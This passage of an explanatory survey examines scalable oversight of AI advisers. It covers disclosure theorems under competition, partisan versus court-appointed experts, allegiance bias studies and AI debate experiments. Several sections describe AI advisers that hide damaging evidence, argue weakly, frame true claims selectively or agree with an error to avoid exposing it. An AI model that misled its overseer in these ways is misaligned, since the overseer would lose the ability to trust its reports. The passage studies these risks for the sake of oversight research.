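In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study how much a person can learn from a single adviser with no competitors. The person tries to guess a series of yes-or-no facts correctly, while the adviser wants as many guesses of "yes" as possible. If the facts are independent of one another, the person gains nothing from the advice.

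For example, suppose a software change has a 30% chance of being sound. Without advice, the overseer assumes it is unsound and is right 70% of the time. The adviser calls every sound change sound, but also three in seven of the unsound ones, so half the changes it calls sound are unsound. The overseer may as well believe the adviser, and is still right 70% of the time. If facts are correlated, the overseer can gain from advice, but by no more than 50% of their unaided score. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six facts in which the gain is about 26%.

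*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the original competition model from one overseer to many users who want different things. If the companies can set a separate rule for each user, and a version of the convex hull condition holds for each user, every user gets a similar guarantee. The guarantee can disappear if each company has to offer everybody the same model.

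Suppose Ann and Ben each face twenty options and get 1 for choosing the right one, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for not choosing. Company 1 gains 1/3 if Ann chooses correctly and 2/3 if Ben makes no choice, while company 2 gains 1/3 if Ben chooses correctly and 2/3 if Ann makes no choice. A model that informs one user informs both, so each company gets 1/3 if both users learn the answer and 2/3 if neither does. If both companies reveal nothing, neither can gain by changing what it reveals, and each user ends up with 0.1 instead of 1.

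Personalisation also keeps a newcomer with unusual preferences from undoing existing users' guarantees, which can happen when everyone uses the same model. The guarantee covers only information that the relevant companies have in common, so it doesn't ensure that a company will reveal something only it knows. It also doesn't account for the drawbacks of personalisation, such as Cahyono's assistants dropping warnings for users who liked short answers.

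### Tests with prompts, films and polls

Collina and colleagues first used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset to test whether weighted averages come close to human preferences. They prompted GPT-4.1-mini to answer as an everyday person with common sense and score each action from 0 to 100, and used these scores as a stand-in for the human's utility. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 rephrasings of the prompt, to simulate 100 imperfect advisers. The best weighted average of the advisers' scores had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's.

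A similar test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and took people's average ratings as the target. The best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%. Results were similar when the 100 prompts were variations on six distinct characters, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films.

The third test compared nine language models' answers to opinion polls in the OpinionQA dataset with those of individual Americans. In each of the four polls shown, the best combination of models with non-negative weights came closer to people's answers than the best single model, and adding models generally helped. The follow-up on personalisation compared models with demographic groups and found some groups harder to match than others. Errors for the hardest groups were 5% to 20% above the average for their category, and the hardest political group to match was "very conservative".

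Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the overseer picks one model, with up to six advisers and three to nine options. Even the worst equilibrium gave the overseer at least as much as the theorem guarantees. In most cases, adding a second adviser brought a significant gain. The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition does not always help when the convex hull condition fails.

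The results from rephrased prompts show that small differences in instructions produce scores that a weighted average can exploit, but they are weak evidence about separately trained models. In the ETHICS test, GPT-4.1-mini produced both the advisers' scores and the "human" ones. Any bias it has under every prompt would therefore affect both sets of scores and would not count as an error.

On MovieLens, where the target was real people's ratings, the simple average of the advisers did worse than the best single adviser. If the advisers' errors had been independent with a mean of zero, averaging 100 advisers would have removed nearly all of the error, so the advisers must have had some errors in common.

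All of these fits also measure average error, while the theorems require a small gap for every decision in every state. Collina and colleagues point out in their follow-up that the average error is only a lower bound on the worst error.

### Diverse preferences and diverse errors

The tests don't separate two ways advisers can differ. Advisers can have diverse preferences, meaning they favor different decisions even when they agree on the facts, or diverse errors, meaning they get different facts wrong. If a model is told to rate films like an average viewer and rates one too highly, it may just be predicting badly. Combining many such predictions can improve them, but this doesn't show that any of the models would reveal evidence to change someone's decision.

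Companies A and B want the doctor to prescribe different drugs. If both trained their models on the same trial, which missed a side effect, neither model will mention that side effect. But two models that both favour surgery may make different factual mistakes. Comparing their answers would expose some of those mistakes, although neither model's developer has a reason to volunteer evidence against surgery.

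The convex hull condition is only about preferences, and the theorems assume that everyone correctly understands how the evidence relates to the world. Researchers can measure how often separately trained models make the same mistakes, but they could not conclude from a low rate that the models' biases cancel.

### Whether imperfect training makes biases cancel

Collina and colleagues suggest that biases might cancel even without commercial rivalry. Suppose every developer tries to give its model the user's values and misses at random, independently of the others and with no error on average. The average of many such models will then be close to the user's values. The condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of models k satisfies

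k > [ln(2mn) − ln δ] / (2ε²),

where m is the number of possible decisions and n the number of possible states.

The ten-test case has two decisions and eleven possible scores. Limiting the overseer's loss to 0.2 with 95% confidence would take 339 models, and limiting it to 0.1 would take 1,356. With six models, the formula gives an ε of about 0.75, which is useless when utilities run from 0 to 1. The formula allows for very large misses, so fewer models would be enough if each developer missed by only a little.

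The bigger problem is the assumption that different developers' errors are independent. If each model's bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the correlation between any two models' biases is 0.5, the standard deviation of the simple average of the biases stays above 0.14 however many models there are.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) gives some reason to expect AI advisers' biases to be correlated. It fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes and found that these utilities became more alike as models became more capable, even across model families. Most models' views on 150 US policy proposals also clustered together. The paper suggests overlapping training data as the cause. A survey, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports that models' values vary but generally lean towards Western liberal ones.

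Competition for customers could also bias models in the same direction. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training models to win over buyers, voters or social media users increased misaligned behaviour in nine out of ten cases. If every developer trains for approval, the models' biases may not cancel out around the user's values.

It is less clear how well fitted utilities predict what a model would do as an adviser. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), such utilities predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing, but there was a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among countries shifted with the context in which the models were deployed. The biases of a group of models might therefore cancel in one setting but not in another.

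A designer who knows how two biases are related may not need many advisers. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider two AI agents that each choose a number and are biased in opposite directions. The designer knows how one bias depends on the other, but not how large either is. If the biases are exactly opposite, a penalty for disagreement is enough.

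Suppose one agent wants to choose a number 0.3 above the right one, the other wants to choose a number 0.3 below it, and each loses the square of its distance from the number it wants. If the designer also penalizes each agent by 4.5 times the squared difference between their two choices, both end up 0.03 from the right number. A larger penalty would bring them closer. But if both agents want to be 0.3 too high, they choose the same number and incur no penalty, so both stay 0.3 too high.

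## Partisan and neutral experts in court

Judges often have to rule on questions of medicine, engineering or accounting that they can't answer themselves. In an *adversarial* system, which English-speaking countries generally use, the parties gather the evidence and the judge or jury decides based on it. In an *inquisitorial* system, such as those of continental Europe and Japan, the judge takes an active part in producing the evidence. Adversarial courts can usually appoint experts too, and lawyers have long argued about whether a judge learns more from two partisan experts or from one neutral expert. An overseer who consults AI systems has a similar choice.

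### How courts choose, pay and question experts

In US courts, each party normally finds and pays its own expert. The party's lawyer questions the expert first, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines. Lawyers can search a whole profession for someone whose views suit their case. CancerNetwork reported a common complaint that opinion on most scientific issues follows a bell curve, and that the two sides recruit from opposite ends of it. The judge may then hear from no expert whose views are near the middle.

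Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence offers an alternative by letting a judge appoint an expert, either one the parties agree on or one the judge chooses. The judge may ask the parties for nominations. The expert must tell the parties about any findings, and either party can question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert to testify, and cross-examine the expert. The judge sets a reasonable fee, which in most civil cases the parties pay in the shares the judge orders. The parties can still call their own experts.

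The committee that drafted the federal rule worried about "the venality of some experts" and about lawyers shopping for a convenient opinion. It also noted the objection that court-appointed experts acquire an "aura of infallibility" they haven't earned. Under the federal rule, the judge decides whether jurors learn who appointed the expert. Tennessee's rule, as published by Tennessee Courts, forbids anyone from telling them.

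Some Australian courts use a hybrid called *concurrent evidence*, or "hot-tubbing". The parties still hire the experts, but the experts meet before the hearing to work out where they agree and disagree. They then testify together and can respond to each other instead of only answering lawyers' questions.

| | Party experts | Court-appointed expert | Concurrent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Each party | The judge, sometimes from the parties' nominations | Usually each party |
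| Who pays them | The party that hired them | In most civil cases, the parties, in shares set by the judge | Usually the party that hired them |
| Who questions them | Both parties' lawyers | Both parties' lawyers, and often the judge | The judge, the lawyers and the other experts |

### Why experts may not take a share of the winnings

Parties usually pay experts for their time. Most US jurisdictions don't allow a party to offer an expert a *contingent fee*, which is due only if the party wins. Lawyers in civil cases often work for contingent fees, but they are openly arguing for a client. The court relies on an expert's own opinion, and an expert who stood to gain from the verdict would have a reason to distort that opinion.

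The ban removes one source of the opposed interests that the disclosure theorems rely on. But unlike a test log, an expert's opinion that a patient would have survived with better care is not verifiable evidence. The judge can examine the medical records but can't check how honestly the expert weighed them.

Experts paid a fixed fee can still have a stake in the result, because they may want to please the law firm so that it hires them again. A court-appointed expert has less reason to please either party, since the judge chooses the expert and sets the fee.

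### Who finds the evidence

One argument for the adversarial system is that each party has a strong reason to look for evidence that helps it. Shin (1998) gives another in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, which compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. The adversarial procedure does better even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because an arbitrator who hears both parties can choose which one has to prove its case.

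A simplified example shows how this can help. Suppose a plaintiff's claim is equally likely to be true or false. The plaintiff has a 90% chance of holding proof of the truth, whichever way it points, and the defendant has a 30% chance. Each shows proof only if it helps their case. If both stay silent, the claim is probably false, because the plaintiff would probably have had proof of a true one, so the arbitrator rules against the plaintiff. That ruling is wrong only if the claim is true and the plaintiff has no proof, which happens in 5% of cases.

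An arbitrator who investigates alone might find proof 60% of the time, which is the average of the two parties' chances. In the other 40% of cases the arbitrator has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the error rate is 20%.

This advantage depends on the arbitrator knowing which party is better informed. If the arbitrator expected the defendant to prove the claim false, and believed the plaintiff whenever both were silent, the error rate would be 35%. If both parties had a 60% chance of holding proof, the error rate would be 20% under either procedure. Two AI advisers with identical files would be equally likely to hold proof, so in this example an overseer would gain nothing from choosing which of them has to prove its case.

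Partisan search also tends to bring out extreme evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on the most favourable evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages a sample, and finds that neither method is always better. Suppose five honest estimates of a repair bill are $40,000, $50,000, $55,000, $60,000 and $95,000. If one party shows the lowest and the other the highest, a judge who splits the difference arrives at $67,500. A neutral investigator who averages all five arrives at $60,000, because the unusually high estimate has much less influence on the result. But the parties may know where to look for evidence, and a neutral investigator who doesn't might miss some of the estimates.

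Competition between parties also costs money. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) models a trial as an auction in which both parties pay their bids, win or lose. The party in the right has a head start, which is larger when the judge does more of the investigating. If damages are 100 and the head start is 20, the parties spend a total of 80 on average. With a head start of 60, they spend 40. Participants in a laboratory version also spent less under the more inquisitorial rules. The model assumes that spending helps a party win without informing the judge, so it leaves out what the judge might learn from the contest.

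Two motivated parties can fail to produce the evidence that matters. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, describe a real dispute over whether the planned site of a school for children with disabilities was on a seismic fault. Both sides had outstanding experts, who the judge said "had become advocates". The defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the question. The judge appointed an expert who recommended specific tests, and the court ordered them. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed construction.

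The defendants had therefore blocked tests without knowing that the results would support their case. The disclosure theorems are most reassuring when the advisers already have the evidence, and here nobody had it.

Sometimes only one party has an expert. Of 45 judges who had appointed an expert once, 13 told Cecil and Willging that a party had offered no expert testimony, typically because it couldn't pay for any. Two AI advisers could have the same problem if one were allowed far fewer tests or file searches than the other.

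### Experiments with mock trials

Block and colleagues (2000) compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in an experiment that Guerra and colleagues describe. Two parties disputed a sum of money before a referee. "Mr. Right" should have won, and "Mr. Wrong" knew something that would discredit his own case. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the fact-finding and the referee only listened until it was time to decide. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the fact-finding and the parties were only witnesses.

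The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the damaging fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when Mr. Right had a clue about it. Presumably a rival who has some idea of what is missing knows what to ask about, and asks more persistently than a neutral referee. This suggests that each AI adviser should at least have a list of the files and tests the other has seen, even if it can't see all of their contents.

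In some of these trials the damaging fact never came out. Shin's theory predicts that adversarial decision-makers will then have an advantage, because they can draw conclusions from a party's silence. But Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that people didn't reason this way, and that the inquisitorial decision-makers were more accurate in these cases. The adversarial ones were more likely to split the money equally, as the economists Dewatripont and Tirole had predicted.

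This is a problem for any design that relies on the overseer to draw conclusions from an adviser's silence, but it is a smaller problem if a rival adviser can supply the missing fact.

Other experiments are more favourable to competing advisers. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested whether competition between two expert witnesses would lead them to tell the truth and lead jurors to trust them. Guerra and colleagues report that competition led to truthful statements and better decisions. Thibaut and colleagues (1972) had either one or two people present the facts of a case. Initially biased decision-makers were less affected by their bias when two people presented the facts. However, the experiment varied who presented the evidence, not who had to find it.

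### Why judges rarely appoint neutral experts

The unreliability of partisan experts gives judges a reason to appoint neutral ones, but most judges surveyed by Cecil and Willging had never done so. Cecil and Willging sent questionnaires to all 537 active federal district judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 had appointed an expert under *Rule 706*, and just over half of those had done so once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a question about the usefulness of such experts thought they could help in at least some cases.

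The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Judges could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Number of judges |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty of finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty of arranging payment | 14 |
| Judges recognise the need too late | 13 |
| Judges are unfamiliar with the procedure | 11 |

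Some judges doubted that neutral experts exist. One said that in most fields "there is no neutral", and that an appointed expert would decide the case according to personal values. Judges who did appoint experts often found them through personal and professional contacts, so those contacts helped determine which opinion the court heard. The parties typically took no part in nominating the experts.

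That opinion carried great weight. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the court had resolved the disputed issue in line with the appointed expert's advice. Of the 58 who answered, only two said it had not. In one group of cases, a court-appointed physician examined many workers who claimed that their working conditions had injured them. The juries followed the physician's findings for every worker, sometimes in the worker's favour and sometimes not.

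These figures don't show that courts trusted neutral experts too much, because a competent expert would often give advice worth following, and nobody knows how often the advice was wrong. In 21 of the cases, the judges added that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the most important one. Still, if a neutral expert made a mistake or left something out, the verdict would probably reflect it.

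Cross-examination is supposed to catch such mistakes. Of 20 judges who described an appointed expert's testimony, 15 said explicitly that at least one party had cross-examined the expert, but Cecil and Willging saw no sign that the questioning was rigorous. A party that loses because of a neutral expert's report has a strong reason to look for faults in it, but may need its own expert to find them. The federal system lets the parties keep their own experts. An overseer who replaced two opposed AI advisers with one neutral adviser would lose this check on the neutral adviser's work.

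Partisan experts created a different difficulty. In 27 of the 45 cases from judges who had made a single appointment, both parties had experts, who often contradicted each other on almost everything. Judges who knew little about the field then tended to distrust both. The theorems assume that the decision-maker can decide correctly once all the evidence is available, but these judges had heard both sides at length and still felt unable to decide.

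The possibility of appointing a neutral expert can be useful even if the judge never does so. About a third of the judges who had appointed one expert had also threatened an appointment to encourage a settlement. Another judge said that raising the subject led lawyers to settle or to "tone down the position of their expert". An overseer might get a similar benefit from occasionally asking a third adviser to check the other two, but only if the possibility of a check affects what they say.

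### How hiring affects an expert's judgement

Opposing experts often disagree in ways that favor the side that hired them. In 23 Texas cases about whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences, agreement between opposing experts' psychopathy scores was 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lawyers might have chosen experts who already leaned their way, or the experts might have started to once they were hired. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call these *selection effects* and *allegiance effects*, and point out that only a true experiment can separate them.

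Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues had already run an experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), in which they deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists into believing that they were advising either the prosecution or the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts received free training in two standard assessment tools and returned about three weeks later to score offenders' files for $100 each. A lawyer met them for 15 minutes and told half of them that the prosecution had hired him, and the others that the defence had. They all then scored the same three files, and some scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed that the job wasn't real.

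One tool was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which gives scores of up to 40. On the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. In research settings, two experts' scores for the same person are within two points of each other 92% of the time. In 29% of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher, which ordinary variation would produce less than 3% of the time. Across the two tools, the differences between the groups were as large as 0.85 standard deviations.

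The experts hadn't chosen their side, so selection couldn't explain the result, and their fee didn't depend on the scores they gave. The experiment therefore shows that an expert can become partisan without being paid for a particular conclusion. It doesn't show that knowing who the client was is enough by itself, because the experts may have hoped for more work and the lawyer's talk may have influenced them.

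Follow-up surveys suggest that many of the experts believed their own scores. They knew that allegiance was a problem in their profession but generally thought it affected other people. Experts in the public sector, for example, suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Some experts may have slanted their scores deliberately and not admitted it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* also notes that not every expert showed bias.

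Experts also select which side they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would accept death penalty cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for any party. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. In a real trial, an expert's existing views and the influence of working for one side may therefore bias the expert in the same direction.

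Two experts may report the same risk score differently. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) describes a survey of 109 experts who use the Static-99R, a tool for estimating the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. The experts reported and interpreted its scores differently depending on which side they usually worked for.

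### Later tests of the effect

Later experiments have produced mixed results. *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions*, by Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues, reports three experiments on a case of alleged sexual abuse. Participants received a letter from either the defence or the prosecution that emphasised the parts of the file supporting its position, and they showed allegiance bias in all three experiments. In two of the experiments, instructions to consider both sides did not remove the bias. But Arbiyah and colleagues later used the same materials and couldn't reproduce it.

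The most recent test also found only a weak effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess witness credibility. Each participant received a letter and phone call notes from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, then read the same deliberately ambiguous file. Among those using the standard method, participants hired by the defence gave an average credibility rating of 21.5 out of 100, and those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer gave 27.6. Across the whole experiment, the effect of which side hired them fell just short of statistical significance.

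Otzipka and Volbert scored the evidence each participant considered most important from −1, if all of it favoured the defence, to +1, if all of it favoured the victim's lawyer. Participants working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the victim's lawyer, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Some participants had filled in a grid comparing each piece of evidence with several explanations, but this didn't measurably reduce the bias.

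This result matters to an overseer even though the ratings barely changed, because two advisers could reach the same conclusion from the same file and still select different facts to support it. If each shows only what it considers important, the overseer will not see facts that seem unimportant to both.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from being hired, because in the experiments with letters, the hiring party also gave participants arguments for its side. Reading one side's arguments first may change how people see the file, whoever pays them. The effect may depend on how clear the evidence is. Otzipka and Volbert cite work by McAuliff and Arter, who found allegiance mainly in ambiguous cases.

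### From expert witnesses to AI advisers

In the disclosure theorems, an adviser's preference affects what it shows but not what it believes, so it can want a change approved while knowing that the change should be rejected. The experiments with forensic experts suggest that, in people, working for one side can also change what they believe. An expert working for the defence may withhold a damaging fact as a tactic, or because they honestly think it doesn't matter.

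An adviser who has come to believe in a side may work hard for it without any reward that depends on the verdict. But such an adviser may misjudge what the evidence supports, and asking them to be honest won't help if they already think they are. The overseer can't simply take the midpoint between two such advisers' judgments either. Murrie and colleagues had no group working for the court, so their results don't show whether working for a side changed the prosecution experts' scores, the defence experts' scores or both.

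The overseer can reduce this problem by asking for material that they can check. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, the allegiance effect was weaker on the Static-99, an assessment tool that is more standardised than the psychopathy checklist and leaves less to judgement. In the example of the ten software tests, an adviser's "low risk" rating depends on judgement, as a psychopathy score does, but the log of a failed test is the same whatever the adviser believes.

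A court sees an expert's opinion only after one party has hired the expert, and can't find out what the same person would have said for the other party. A developer of AI advisers, however, can give two copies of a model the same file, assign them different sides and compare their judgements. A third copy with no side would supply the comparison group that Murrie and colleagues lacked.

The comparison with human experts has limits, because experts have personal reasons to stop short of saying whatever would win. Opposing lawyers can bring up old testimony that contradicts the new, colleagues can complain to a professional body, and a deliberate lie under oath can lead to a prosecution for perjury. A language model doesn't lose a licence or pay damages, so a developer has to build any such restraint into its training or into the checks on its work.

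AI advisers may also lack some causes of human bias. Otzipka and Volbert list team feeling, a tendency to focus on evidence that fits the client's position, and financial dependence on the client. A model that assesses a single file does not depend on a client for future fees. But its instructions do state which side it is on, much as the experts' letters did, and its developers can test directly whether those instructions change its judgement.

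## Assigning opposite sides to two AI advisers

The easiest way to set two AI advisers against each other is to give two copies of a model the same question, instruct each to defend a different answer, and let a judge decide between them. Most experiments on debate work this way.

An *assigned side* is a position that someone tells an adviser to defend, whatever the adviser believes. In the ten-test case, before either copy had seen the results, the overseer could tell one to argue for approving the software change and the other to argue for rejecting it. A *chosen position* is one that the adviser reaches on its own. For example, it might read the six passes and four failures and conclude that the change should be rejected. Two advisers who choose their own positions may well agree.

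An assigned side also differs from a scripted role, because the adviser has to find its own arguments and those arguments can change the verdict. A language model might still treat the assignment as a part to play and write what a debater on that side would typically write, whether or not it is likely to convince this judge.

The disclosure theorems assume that advisers have preferences about the decision, and assigning a model a side doesn't necessarily give it any. A model instructed to argue for rejection may show failed tests and hide passed ones, as an adviser that prefers rejection would, but that doesn't mean it cares which way the decision goes.

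### The usual design

A typical experiment has five steps.

1. The experimenters take a question with one right answer and one wrong one.
2. They run two copies of the same model with nearly identical instructions, apart from the answer each copy has to defend. Neither side can then win by being the more capable model.
3. The debaters write short arguments for a fixed number of rounds, often three. In each round they write simultaneously and see only what the other wrote in earlier rounds, so neither can reply to the other's final argument.
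4. A judge who doesn't have the answer key reads the exchange and picks an answer.
5. The experimenters repeat the judgement with the two debaters' arguments in the opposite order.

Leaving out the last step can badly distort the results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one of several small models used as judges, Gemma-3-4B, picked the correct statement 67.7% of the time when the argument for it came first and 27.3% of the time when that argument came second.

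This design guarantees that the judge hears an argument for each answer. In the experiments, one of those answers is always right because the experimenters have the answer key. An overseer has no key, so the right decision may be one that neither adviser is assigned to defend, such as postponing.

Assigning opposite sides to two advisers doesn't guarantee that either will try to win. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective" and that they were not allowed to concede, but a model can argue weakly without conceding. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* notes that the theoretical guarantees of debate apply only to debaters that have become good at the game through training on the judge's verdicts. The debaters in these experiments were only prompted.

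Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the overseer reaches the correct verdict, the debaters can still choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. For example, an overseer might rightly approve a software change but come away with an impression of it that suits one of the debaters.

### Hidden and visible evidence

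In early experiments, assigning sides helped judges when the debaters had a source that the judges lacked. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used much the same set-up as Michael and colleagues, with science-fiction stories and checked quotations, but had language models do all the debating. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For model judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

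Khan and colleagues warned that debate might not work without the checked quotations. A debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to check it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic problems where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy. But on the problems where judges saw everything, those weaker than the debaters did little or no better after a debate than when answering on their own, and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse. On the reading tasks, judges did best when they were given the text.

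Much of the benefit in the story experiments therefore seems to have come from showing the judge hidden passages. The disclosure theorems, which assume verifiable evidence, describe that situation. A judge who already has all the evidence needs help reasoning about it, which the theorems don't cover.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues assigned sides to debaters who had no private source. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic travel proved unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in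 three turns of at most 100 words.

The experimenters worried that a model trained to be truthful might read a false statement so loosely that both debaters made the same claim in different words. They therefore required each debater to base its case on a broader claim and never assume the opposite one. In the supersonic debate, one debater had to assume that people have built supersonic aircraft, and the other that nobody has built a reliable one, "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge". The second debater followed this instruction and wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

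This rule keeps the advisers in disagreement by making one of them assert things that the model could very probably recognize as false, with no checked quotations to limit what it says. The rule may also have made the false side easier to spot, since a reader who has heard of Concorde can dismiss the whole argument.

Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human decisions, but their main result comes from 92 people who judged a pair of statements, read a debate about it and judged it again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Sixteen of them switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The people who questioned a consultant still became more confident, by 16 points, compared with 10 points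 for those who read a debate.

The switches clearly favour debate, but the final scores are weaker evidence for it. People who had read a debate were right only slightly more than half the time, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group had also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

In a further test, 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then judged a different pair on the same topic. They scored 50.6% on the first pair and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than guessing. The best result came from combining judges' votes. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate in threes and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people discussed a debate with one another, the discussion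 itself did not improve their accuracy.

Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows their accuracy when the experimenters had not told them to hold any particular belief beforehand.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
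| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate, and it might still confuse them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would fit the earlier results on hidden evidence.

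### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not assign sides in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of a model solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution, decides whether to agree or disagree, and must then keep to that stance. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compare this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

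The problems were programming tasks and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge saw the problem and the solution. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking, among correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

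| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
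| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three pairings gained, while the small changes in the other two were within the range of chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing's gain shrank to 7.3 points. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the first three pairings. Most of the improvement came from judges approving 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, while rejecting about as many correct ones as before.

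Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge must also treat what the critic says as a claim to check rather than testimony to summarise. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and both failed in the other two, so the results can't show whether either condition alone would be enough.

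The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing. On the programming tasks, giving the judge a second consultant who also argued for the solution did not produce the same gain.

One objection is that a critic who may agree with the consultant is a grader rather than an adversary. The main worry about future AI advisers is that they might try to mislead the overseer, and nobody in this experiment had a reason to. Elasky and colleagues accept the description, calling their critic "closer to a verifier than an advocate", but reply that this makes the comparison fairer because the consultant never has to defend an answer it would not have given. They also want to train models on both this game and a zero-sum one. Their proposed rewards would set the two advisers against each other when they disagree and penalise both if they agree on a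 wrong answer.

The reply deals with the fairness of the comparison, but the objection still matters to an overseer who wants opposed incentives. These critics found errors because they were capable and followed the prompt. A critic with a reason to hide an error could agree with the solution, and the judge would hear no case against it. An adviser assigned to oppose the solution must at least say something against it.

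### Holding advisers to their first answers

Two advisers can also choose their own starting positions and then be required to stick to them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three procedures on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two different models had disagreed and one was right. The judges got only about 20% of the questions right unaided.

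| Procedure | Average accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|
| Each adviser defends its first answer against the other | 49.2% |
| Each adviser argues separately, without seeing the other's case | 57.0% |
| The advisers look for the source of their disagreement and may switch | 62.1% |

These judges did worse when the advisers had to keep disagreeing than when the advisers never spoke to each other. Stronger judges, however, did about three points better when the advisers had to keep disagreeing than when the advisers could switch sides.

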